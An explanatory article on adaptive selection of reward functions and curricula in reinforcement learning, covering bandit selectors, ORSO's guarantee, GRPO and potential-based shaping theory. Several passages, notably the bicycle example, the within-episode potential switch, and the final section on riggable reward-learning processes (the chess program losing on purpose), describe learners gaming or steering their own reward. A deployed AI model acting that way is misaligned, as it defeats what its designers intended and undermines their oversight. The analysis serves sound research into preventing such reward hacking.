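# Adaptive selection among reward functions and training curricula in reinforcement learning

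## How a learner's own record can decide its next training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. They usually choose one reward before training starts and don't change it. In adaptive selection, a program uses the learner's results so far to pick the reward, or the practice tasks, for the next stretch of training. The argument for doing this is that a reward or task that helps a beginner may no longer help once the learner is skilled, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

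### Policies, rewards and curricula

A learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a robot hand, the policy is typically a neural network that turns joint positions and camera images into motor commands. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which turns a prompt into a reply. Training changes the learner's behaviour by changing the numbers inside the network.

Suppose the hand has to lift a block off a table. The designers can use a simple score, called the task reward, of 1 if the block is in the air at the end of a trial and 0 if it isn't. This reward measures what they want, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained hand moves more or less at random and almost never lifts the block, so it gets a long run of zeros that give no information about what to change. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with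 a robot arm that must open a box and put a block inside. The arm would need a long sequence of correct movements to earn any reward, and random movement is very unlikely to produce that sequence.

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an easier and denser score that leads the learner toward a high task reward. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of reward with simulated robot hands that turn an object to a target orientation. The task reward counts the moments at which the rotation error is below 0.1. The shaping reward that human engineers wrote for the same task penalizes distance between the object and its target position, increases as the rotation error shrinks, and subtracts a little for large motor commands. Almost any movement changes this score, so the learner can learn from almost any movement. But a high shaping reward doesn't guarantee a high task reward.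 *ORSO* gives the example of an agent that has to find an exit and earns shaping reward for avoiding obstacles, which could avoid them perfectly and never leave.

Nobody has a formula for how helpful a written answer is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons of answers. It predicts which answers people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the language model's reward (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). These predictions approximate human judgment unevenly. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) point out in *LASeR* that creativity matters a great deal in judging a story, while correctness matters more in judging a mathematical solution, so a reward model built for one kind of text may score the other badly.

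A curriculum is the order or proportions in which a learner trains on its tasks. Much the same methods can choose a curriculum or a reward function, although the curriculum determines what the learner practises and the reward defines what counts as doing well.

### Fixed signal, hand-planned schedule, adaptive selection

The robot hand has three possible shaping rewards: one for reaching (the palm gets closer to the block), one for grasping (the fingers close on it) and one for lifting (the block rises). Real projects use similar lists. *DemoStart* (2024) includes an experiment on a multi-fingered hand with separate rewards for reaching, lifting, hovering and inserting, which took considerable engineering to design.

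With a fixed signal, the engineers pick one reward, or one weighted sum of all three, and use it throughout training. With a hand-planned schedule, they might allot the first third of training to reaching, the next to grasping and the last to lifting. The schedule is the same whether the hand learns to reach in an hour or never learns at all. With adaptive selection, the hand's results determine the next training signal. A rule that moves on to grasping once the hand reaches the block in 90% of trials falls in between. A person planned the order, but the hand's results determine the timing, so it counts as a simple form of adaptive selection.

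The program that makes the choice is the selector, and it works in a loop:

1. The selector picks one of the candidate signals, say the grasp reward.
2. The training algorithm updates the policy on that signal for one stage, which could be many hours of simulated practice or a single batch of prompts.
3. An evaluation measures the selection criterion, the quantity that the selector tries to raise. For the hand this could be the share of trials in which the block leaves the table.
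4. The selector adds the result to its record, revises its estimate of what the grasp reward is worth, and goes back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 generally need to use different measures. A hand that has just practised reaching will score well on the reach reward even if reaching was the wrong thing to practise. Scores on different shaping rewards also aren't comparable, because each reward has its own scale. In ORSO, each policy trains on a shaping reward, but the selector evaluates it on the task reward.

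The loop also gives the selector only partial feedback, because training with the grasp reward in this stage doesn't show what the lift reward would have done instead.

### The four choices that define a scheme

Anyone who uses a learner's record to select its next training signal has to decide which signals are candidates, how to choose among them, how often the choice may change, and whether each signal trains its own policy or all of them train one policy in turn.

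A selector can only choose rewards that are on its list of candidates, so the quality of that list limits the whole scheme. Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the candidate rewards as code, usually 4, 8 or 16 at a time, and discarded any that failed to run or returned invalid numbers. Because a whole batch may be poor, their system also replaces the list from time to time. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one so far, and half are written from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues took ready-made reward models from a public leaderboard. In *Actor-Curator* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026), the reward stays the same and the candidates are tens of thousands of training problems.

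Most of the trouble can come from the selection criterion, because the selector will optimize whatever the criterion measures. The task reward is the natural criterion when someone can write it down. Zhang and colleagues name the need for a task reward as a main limitation of their method, since it is hard to say what that reward should be for a goal like making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait. Gu and colleagues use improvement as the criterion. After each update, they compare the probability that the new model gives to its earlier answers with the probability that the old model gave them. If the better-than-average answers have become more likely, the problem that produced them gets the credit. Nguyen and colleagues reward their selector for low training loss, which means that the language model has learned to separate the answers a reward model ranks higher from those it ranks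 lower. This takes little computation and needs no correct answers, but low loss only shows that the reward model's rankings are easy to learn, and they may still be wrong.

Switching often gives the selector more data and lets it react sooner, but switching too often makes each measurement noisy. It can also hide the value of a slower reward, which may eventually overtake one that brings quick gains and then stalls. The systems here range from switching at every training batch to switching after one hundredth of a normal training run.

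The last choice, between separate policies and a shared one, changes the problem more than the others do. If the reach, grasp and lift rewards each train their own policy, a stage spent on a bad reward only wastes time, because the other policies don't change. The selector is then searching for the single best reward and can drop bad ones along the way. But no policy trains on the reach reward first and the lift reward afterwards, so the search can't produce a curriculum.

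If all three rewards train one policy in turn, skills carry over. Reaching practice puts the fingers near the block, where the policy can start learning from the grasp reward. But a long stage on a reward that favours open fingers could undo the grasp. An early choice therefore changes what the policy can learn from every later reward, and the selector can't reverse that choice unless the engineers have saved an older copy of the network. The learner's behaviour also affects the measurements used to choose its next reward, which gives it a possible way to steer them.

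Riedmiller and colleagues gave each reward its own policy and used a scheduler to decide which policy controls the robot arm for the next 150 time steps. All the policies learn from the pooled experience. After the "move the object" policy runs, the arm tends to be near the object, where the lifting policy can find its reward by chance. Early choices therefore affect later learning through the shared data, even though the policies are separate.

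| System | Candidate signals | Selection criterion | When it switches | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Shaping rewards written by GPT-4 | Task reward | After 1/100 of a normal training run | One per reward |
| Riedmiller and colleagues | Simple rewards such as touch or movement, plus the task reward | Task reward | Every 150 steps within a trial | One per reward, pooled experience |
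| Nguyen and colleagues | Reward models | Low training loss | Every batch | One shared |
| Gu and colleagues | Training problems | Policy improvement | Every training step | One shared |

### Choosing with a bandit algorithm

Most of these selectors are based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. He may never discover a better machine if he always plays the one that looks best, but he wastes pulls on bad machines if he keeps trying them all. His regret is how much less he wins than if he had played the best machine from the start. For a selector, the machines are the candidate signals, a pull is a stage of training, and the payoff is the selection criterion.

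A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, called UCB1, the gambler tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of times he has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for options with few trials, it shrinks as trials accumulate, and it creeps up again for any option that he leaves alone.

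This example applies the rule to the robot hand, with invented numbers and one shared policy. The payoff of a stage is its gain in task reward, rescaled so that 1 is the largest gain the engineers expect. In the first three stages, the payoff is 0.1 for the lift reward, 0.2 for the reach reward and 0.5 for the grasp reward. The lift payoff is low because the hand can't yet hold anything.

| Round | t | Lift | Reach | Grasp | Choice | Payoff |
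|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 + 1.48 = 1.58 | 0.20 + 1.48 = 1.68 | 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 | Grasp | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 + 1.67 = 1.77 | 0.20 + 1.67 = 1.87 | 0.55 + 1.18 = 1.73 | Reach | 0.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.10 + 1.79 = 1.89 | 0.10 + 1.27 = 1.37 | 0.55 + 1.27 = 1.82 | Lift | 0.9 |

In round 1 all the bonuses are equal, so the selector picks the stage with the highest average. By round 2 it has tried grasping twice, so the bonus for grasping has fallen and the selector picks reaching again, although reaching has a lower average. The hand can already reach, so it gains nothing. In round 3 the bonus for lifting has grown enough to outweigh its poor average, so the selector picks lifting, which yields 0.9 because the hand can now hold the block.

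The rule chooses badly in round 4. Lifting's latest measurement is 0.9, but its average is still only 0.5 because it includes a measurement from before the hand could grasp. With equal bonuses of 1.34, grasping scores 1.89 and lifting 1.84, so the rule goes back to grasping. UCB1 assumes that each option has a fixed mean, so it gives old measurements as much weight as new ones. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret grows only logarithmically under this assumption, but an improving learner violates it.

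How the values drift depends on whether the training signals have separate policies or share one. In ORSO, a reward's value changes only when the selector uses it, because that reward's policy doesn't learn at other times. With a shared policy, every value can change at every stage, including the values of signals the selector hasn't tried for a long time. Gu and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of their setting, because a problem's usefulness depends on the current model and changes as the model improves. A problem that is far too hard now may later become the best one available, and later still become too easy. A selector can respond by giving recent results more weight or by never ruling out any option completely.

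Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", for payoffs about which the gambler can make no statistical assumptions. UCB1 always picks the option with the highest score, whereas Exp3 picks at random, with odds that depend on each option's weight. A good payoff multiplies the weight of the option that produced it. Before updating the weight, the algorithm divides the payoff by the probability of drawing that option, so a payoff of 0.5 from an option with a one-in-ten chance counts as 5. This compensates for how seldom the option is drawn. Exp3 also mixes in some uniformly random choice so that options with poor early results still get occasional trials. With three options and a mixing rate of 0.1, each option's chance of being drawn stays above about 3%.

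Even Exp3 fits training imperfectly, because its basic analysis assumes that the payoffs, however erratic, are set in advance and don't depend on the selector's choices. In the example, lifting had a payoff of 0.9 because the selector had chosen grasping earlier.

The language-model systems adapt both ideas to choose from longer lists of options and use more information. Nguyen and colleagues use LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 that also uses a numerical summary of the prompts in the batch, so it can learn to prefer one reward model for mathematics and another for stories. Gu and colleagues use exponential weights and divide by the probability of selection, much as Exp3 does. They have too many problems to keep a useful tally for each, so they train a second neural network, the curator, to predict a problem's weight from its text.

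### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A training algorithm has to convert the selected signal into changes in the policy. For language models, a common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in the DeepSeekMath work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it in detail. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Because GRPO compares answers within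 the group, it doesn't need the additional network that older methods use to estimate how much reward to expect.

A group with identical rewards therefore gives the model nothing to learn from. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof that the reward then does not change the policy. Only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the developers use one, can still change it. Groups with identical rewards are common in practice. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts in a group about 43% of the time. In an experiment in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of training.

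So GRPO already favours problems at the edge of the model's ability, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls "a natural curriculum". This is wasteful, though, because the model has to write a whole group of answers before the group can be identified as useless. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists DAPO and GRESO among the remedies. DAPO detects useless groups and samples again, while GRESO uses a prompt's past rewards to predict that it will be uninformative and skips it before the model writes any answers.

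## What theory proves about changing the reward during training

A shaping reward is given for intermediate steps, and a learner can end up pursuing it instead of completing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a learner in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it earned a reward for the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

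### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives its task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner receives a promising state's potential as extra reward when it enters that state and loses it when it leaves.

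Adding up these payments over a run of T steps, with the usual discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and so does every later potential except the last. The last term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, and in a task that does end, the designer can make it zero by giving every end state a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the learner does. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount and can't change which policy is best.

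Consider a chain of three states, start, middle and goal, with γ = 0.9. From the middle, the learner can move to the goal or back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). If the potentials are 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the goal, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for moving from the start to the middle, −3.2 for moving back and −5 for moving from the middle to the goal. The table compares this shaping reward with a flat bonus of 3 for every move from start to middle.

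| Route | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With a flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.00 | 7.00 | 12.00 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 7.29 | 5.29 | 12.72 |
| Back and forth forever | 0.00 | −2.00 | 15.79 |

Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every route by exactly 2, so their ranking stays the same. The flat bonus reverses the ranking, so the policy with the highest return never reaches the goal, much as in the bicycle example.

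The potential must be zero at the end states. If a dead end next to the middle state ended the episode with no task reward but had a potential of 20, moving into it would earn 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13, compared with 10 − 5 = 5 for the goal. No later step would subtract the 20, because the episode would be over.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if designers don't know how actions lead from one state to another, potential differences are the only shaping rewards guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other shaping rewards may also leave it unchanged in a particular environment.

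These results don't guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled its value under the best policy, but anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In a grid world where a move succeeds about 80% of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. The theory also doesn't reliably predict how neural networks respond. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change the best policy, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2025 in which it made shaping noticeably more effective.

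### Potentials that change over time

A designer who learns more during training may want to revise the potentials. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential carries a time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the learner arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. When the learner leaves a state, the potential subtracted must be the one the state had on arrival, even if the designer has changed it since. The terms of the sum then cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀).

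They tested the proof on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, using potentials that never converged. One learner received a random potential between 0 and 50 for every state it entered. Another received random potentials that tended to increase with distance from the goal, which encouraged it to move away. Over 100 repetitions, both still learned the 41-step route, although they took longer than a learner without shaping.

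In a two-player coordination game, players without shaping settled on the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Players given random shaping rewards did so more often because the rewards changed what they explored. This kind of shaping can therefore affect what learners find, for better or worse, without changing the set of good solutions.

A selector can switch between potential-based rewards from one episode to the next without changing the best policy, provided that every potential is zero at the end states. This works because the potential stays fixed within each episode.

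Switching within an episode is riskier. In the three-state chain, suppose the selector uses the original potentials while the learner is at the start, then switches to a second set once the learner reaches the middle. In the second set, the middle has a potential of 1 instead of 5. Either set is safe on its own. With the switch, the learner earns 2.5 on the way to the middle and another 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 on the way back, instead of losing 3.2. Going back and forth forever now has a return of 16.9, compared with 10.6 for going straight to the goal. The process is riggable because the learner's own movements trigger the switch. Devlin and Kudenko's rule would prevent this by subtracting the full 5 when the learner leaves the middle.

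A single switch at a fixed time creates no loop, but it leaves one term uncancelled, the difference between the old and new potentials of the learner's state at the switch. A learner that can anticipate the switch gains by being in a state where that difference is favorable.

Algorithms that store old experience and train on it again raise a similar problem. If engineers update only the arrival potential of a stored step, the shaping rewards no longer match. Bahrpeyma notes that if they recompute both potentials from the current version, each step again has the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe. The learner then faces a slightly different problem after every revision, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it adapts.

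The guarantee is also harder to interpret when the potentials depend on the learner, as they do if a selector uses the learner's record. The shaping rewards still cancel along any single run, but the reward for a step now depends on things outside the state, such as the learner's value estimates or stored experience. Bahrpeyma argues that the proof then applies only to a much larger problem that includes those things, and doesn't establish that the best policy for the original task stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses Devlin and Kudenko's result to justify improving a potential throughout training, without this qualification.

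Most shaping rewards that people write aren't potential differences. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert them. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes it, the method reverses the sign of the reward, trains a second value function on the result and uses that function as a changing potential. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so what remains after the cancellation depends on the learner's first action and can favour the wrong one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, which leaves only the task reward.

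### ORSO and its guarantee

The rewards that GPT-4 writes for ORSO don't have the potential form either, so training on one of them could produce a policy that does poorly on the task. That does less harm when each reward has its own policy and the policies are compared by task reward. In ORSO, Zhang and colleagues generate K candidate rewards, create an untrained policy for each, and run the usual selection loop for T rounds. When the selector picks a policy again, its training resumes where it stopped. After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy with the best task performance and the reward that trained it.

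Any bandit rule can be used for the choice in each round, but the proof is for Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing (D3RB), which Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano introduced in 2024. D3RB is designed to keep the candidates' total regrets about equal, so a candidate that accumulates regret quickly gets fewer stages.

A policy's regret here is the gap between its task performance and that of the best possible policy. A candidate's regret coefficient, d, is its total regret over its first n stages divided by √n, or a small positive minimum, d_min, if that is larger. The candidate's total regret is therefore at most d√n. If the best possible score is 1, a candidate that always scores 0.6 has a total regret of 40 after 100 stages and a coefficient of 4. After 400 stages, its total regret is 160 and its coefficient is 8. A candidate has to keep closing the gap to stop its coefficient from growing.

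The selector can't calculate d, because nobody knows the best possible score. It starts with an estimate of d_min for every candidate and always picks the one with the lowest estimated d√n. After each stage, it checks the estimate by adding d/√n, the average regret that the estimate allows for, and a margin for noise to the candidate's average score. If the total is still below what another candidate has reliably averaged, the estimate must be too low, and the selector doubles it. It then doesn't pick that candidate again until a rival with an unchanged estimate has had four times as many stages as before, relative to the candidate's own.

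Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's total regret stays below

6d\*√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) ln(K ln T / δ))

where n\* is the number of stages the best candidate has had, d\* is its current regret coefficient and c is a constant that allows for noise. The first term is roughly six times the regret of the best candidate itself. If d\* stays steady, a rival that remains a fixed distance below the optimum can use up only about √n\* stages, give or take a constant and a logarithm, before it reaches the limit. Dann and colleagues' earlier bound depended on the square of the largest coefficient the best candidate had ever had. The new bound uses only the current one, so a bad start no longer counts against that candidate for the rest of training.

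This improvement depends on Assumption 4.2, which requires one candidate to have a total task reward at least as high as every rival's after any number of stages. That candidate's own average must also never fall. Because it has to be level or ahead from the first stage, it can start slowly only if all its rivals do too. This limits Zhang and colleagues' claim that the result allows for a best candidate with a slow start.

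They also mistakenly treat an average that never falls as equivalent to a regret coefficient that never rises. The candidate that always scores 0.6 has a constant average, but its coefficient doubles between stages 100 and 400. The coefficient never rises only if the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

### When learning curves cross

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the selection problem with one reward that looks better early in training but then levels off, and another that overtakes it. Their assumption excludes many cases of this kind. Suppose reward A's policy scores 0.6 at every stage, while reward B's policy scores 0.2 for its first 50 stages and 0.9 after that.

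B has the better policy from stage 51 on, but the assumption compares totals. A's total is still higher after 116 stages each, at 69.6 to 69.4, and B's total passes it at stage 117, at 70.3 to 70.2. Neither total is ahead throughout, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If training stops before either has had 117 stages, A satisfies the assumption, even though B may already have the better policy.

D3RB does badly on these curves. With exact measurements and a d_min of 1, the two rewards share the stages equally at first. After B's 7th stage, its average plus the allowance is 0.2 + 1/√7 = 0.58, which is below A's 0.6, so the selector doubles B's estimate. It does so again after B's 26th stage. From then on, its target is 16 stages of A for each stage of B, and B reaches its 51st stage only after A has had about 800. Strict alternation would have reached that point by round 102. With a d_min of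 0.5, the wait would grow to about 3,200 stages of A. Zhang and colleagues' main runs allowed 500 to 1,500 stages in total, so some of them would have been too short to discover B.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee has limits. It bounds regret relative to the best possible policy, so if no reward on the list can produce that policy, even the best candidate's regret keeps growing, and the bound grows with it. It also counts performance throughout training, while engineers usually care about the final policy.

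### When choosing an option changes its value

Each of ORSO's candidates improves only when the selector trains it. Bandit theorists call such options "rested" and options that change whether or not they are chosen "restless". *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli et al., 2022) studies both kinds, assuming that an option's expected payoff never falls and that each gain is no larger than the one before.

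These assumptions let a selector estimate what a neglected option could have scored by now if it had been chosen in every round. The selector does this by extending the option's recent trend in a straight line. For example, suppose the selector has used an option in 10 of the first 70 rounds, its latest score is 0.3, and each recent use has added 0.01. Sixty more uses could have raised the score to 0.9 at most, so the option is worth trying again, even against a rival that always scores 0.6. A rule based on past averages would rate the option at 0.3 or less. In favourable cases, the regret of Metelli and colleagues' method grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

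Reward B violates their assumption, because it gains nothing for 50 stages and then jumps by 0.7. Metelli and colleagues proved that when large gains can come late, for every algorithm there are problems on which its regret grows in proportion to T. B shows why, since its scores until stage 51 are identical to those of a reward that never gets past 0.2. A selector that relies on scores alone can find B only if it would also spend 50 stages on every useless reward with the same early scores.

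If all the rewards train one shared policy, choosing one also changes the value of the others, and ordinary regret becomes misleading. In the earlier robot-hand example, the lift reward had a payoff of 0.1 at first and 0.9 after the hand had practised grasping. Ordinary regret compares the selector with a strategy that always chooses the lift reward, and it scores that strategy using lifting's payoff in each round of the selector's own run. It therefore credits the strategy with the 0.9 payoff, even though always choosing lifting would have left out the grasping practice.

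Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret in 2012 to fix this. It compares the selector's results with those it would have had by choosing lifting from the start, including the effects of those choices on later payoffs. In that case, a hand that never learned to grasp might have stayed near 0.1.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if payoffs may depend on the entire history of choices, because one early mistake could lower all later payoffs. If payoffs depend only on the last few choices, the selector can repeat each choice for a block of rounds, long enough for the effects of earlier choices to wear off, and pass the block's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm. With Exp3, policy regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T for Exp3's ordinary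 regret.

This is an argument for switching less often, but it's unclear how far it applies to neural networks, which can carry the effects of early training for a very long time. The benchmark is still a single option used throughout, so a selector could match the best fixed reward and do much worse than a good sequence of rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting.

### Fitting the reward to the current policy

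Bandit selectors estimate how useful a reward is by training on it. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate how much a reward should help the current policy. They assume a teacher who already has a good policy for the task, called the target policy. In each round, the teacher designs the reward that is most informative for the current learner, and the learner trains on it.

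Ideally, informativeness would be the learner's performance after one update on the reward. Measuring that directly would mean running the update for every reward under consideration, so Devidze and colleagues derive an approximation from a simple learning algorithm. In the version they use in practice, the informativeness of a reward R is the average, over the states and actions that the learner currently visits, of

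μ\*(s) × π(a|s) × [A\*(s, a) − A\*(s, π)] × [R(s, a) − R(s, π)]

The first factor is how often the target policy visits state s, and the second is the learner's probability of taking action a there. A\*(s, a) is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following the target policy, compared with following the target policy from the start. The third factor is how much better the action is than the learner's average action, and the fourth is how much higher its designed reward is. A reward scores well if it is higher for good actions in important states that the learner reaches.

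Suppose a state has one right action and one wrong action. The wrong action is worth 2 less than the right one, and the designed reward gives +1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. While the learner picks each half the time, the state contributes 0.5 to the total, before any weighting for how often the policies visit it. Once the learner picks the right action 90% of the time, the contribution drops to about 0.06. This drop matters most when the reward has to be simple and one number must serve several states, because the teacher can then set that number to suit the states where the learner still makes mistakes.

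The teacher may only use rewards under which each action is at least as bad, relative to the target policy, as it is under the original reward. If the target policy is optimal, every policy that is optimal under such a reward is also optimal for the original task. The teacher can therefore revise the reward between episodes without changing the goal, even though the reward isn't a potential difference.

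Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the learner matches the target after a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. The learner in this setting always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and each new reward function steers it away from at least the worst action it still takes. But a fixed reward function that rewarded the right action in every state and penalized the rest would teach the same learner in one round. The theorem therefore shows that the adaptive method works, but not that adapting the reward is better than keeping it fixed.

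The evidence for an advantage comes from two small navigation tasks. In the first, the learner had 30 steps to cross a grid of four rooms and earned a reward only at the goal. The designed rewards had to be the same for all cells in a 3 × 3 block, except the goal cell. Devidze and colleagues compared their method with three fixed rewards: the original one, one that met the constraints but was chosen without regard to informativeness, and one designed with an earlier informativeness measure that did not depend on the learner's policy. Averaged over 40 runs, learners with the adaptive reward reached good performance considerably faster. The gap was larger for a group of five learners with different bad habits at the doorways, as expected if the benefit came from fitting the reward to the learner. Results were similar over 30 runs of the second task, in which the learner had to fetch a key before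 going to the goal.

The teacher revised the reward every five episodes, while the learner updated its policy every two. Devidze and colleagues warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable, and they have no theory of when this happens. When they revised the reward only every 100 or 1,000 episodes, the results varied less and overall performance was no worse. The need for a target policy is a larger obstacle. They used an optimal one in these experiments, and although they argue that a weaker one can be enough, engineers may not have even a weaker one for a new task.

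## What theory says about a learner that can influence its own reward

With either a bandit selector or Devidze and colleagues' teacher, the learner's behaviour can affect which reward function it is given. The three-state chain showed how harmful this can be when the learner's own movements trigger a switch. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of the problem. It examines when a learner that is still learning its reward function, while already trying to maximise it, can gain by influencing what it learns.

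### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

In their model, the learner takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function R gives every history a score, and a process ρ gives every history a probability for each reward function, written P(R | h, ρ). The learner knows how the process works. It chooses its policy π to maximise its expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

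V = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

Here ξ is the learner's prior, its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The policy affects V through the history it produces, which determines both the reward function and the score that function gives the history.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker reward R_B gives 10 and the doctor reward R_D gives 1. In BD, one of four possible worlds, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on which worlds it considers possible.

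| Possible worlds | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Only BD | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

A process is riggable if the learner's behaviour can shift the expected result. To state this exactly, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, each weighted by its probability after history h. The process is unriggable if, for every history so far h_m, the sum

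Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. A child who knows that the parents disagree fails this test, because choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career.

Uninfluenceable processes have to meet a stricter condition. The reward must be a fact about the environment, which the history only helps the learner to discover. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

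P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

If the parents always agree, η assigns R_B to the world BB and R_D to the world DD, and asking either parent reveals which world it is. If all four worlds are equally likely, no such η exists, because it would have to assign both R_B and R_D to BD, the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". In that world, the child becomes certain of R_B after asking the mother, but certain of R_D after asking the father. The process is still unriggable, because each parent says "banker" half the time.

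### How an unriggable process can go wrong

Suppose a coin toss decides which side a program plays in a game of chess. If the program plays White, its reward R_W is 1 when White wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays Black, its reward is 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The program still does best by swapping, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

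Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 connects the two properties. For any unriggable process ρ with prior ξ, there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′ with a prior ξ′, possibly over a larger set of environments, such that for every history h, action a and observation o

P(o | h, a, ξ) = P(o | h, a, ξ′) and e_ρ(h) = e_ρ′(h)

The learner sees the same observations with the same probabilities and has the same expected reward function after every complete history, so the same policies are optimal.

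The uninfluenceable process given by this equivalence stops the learner from changing the reward, but the reward can still be a bad one. For the child who considers all four worlds equally likely, the matching process assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world BB, 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B to DD, and an even mixture of R_B and R_D to the other two. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and their rewards average to R_B, as they should. But the rewards assigned to BB and DD don't match anything a parent recommended. In the chess case, the theorem produces an uninfluenceable process under which the program still swaps its reward and loses on purpose.

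Riggable processes allow a worse failure, in which the learner chooses an action that scores lower under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the parents disagree, as in the world BD, and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. Under the banker reward, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. Under the doctor reward, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both, yet the child asks the mother, because it then learns R_B and scores 9, whereas asking the father would lead it to learn R_D and score 1.

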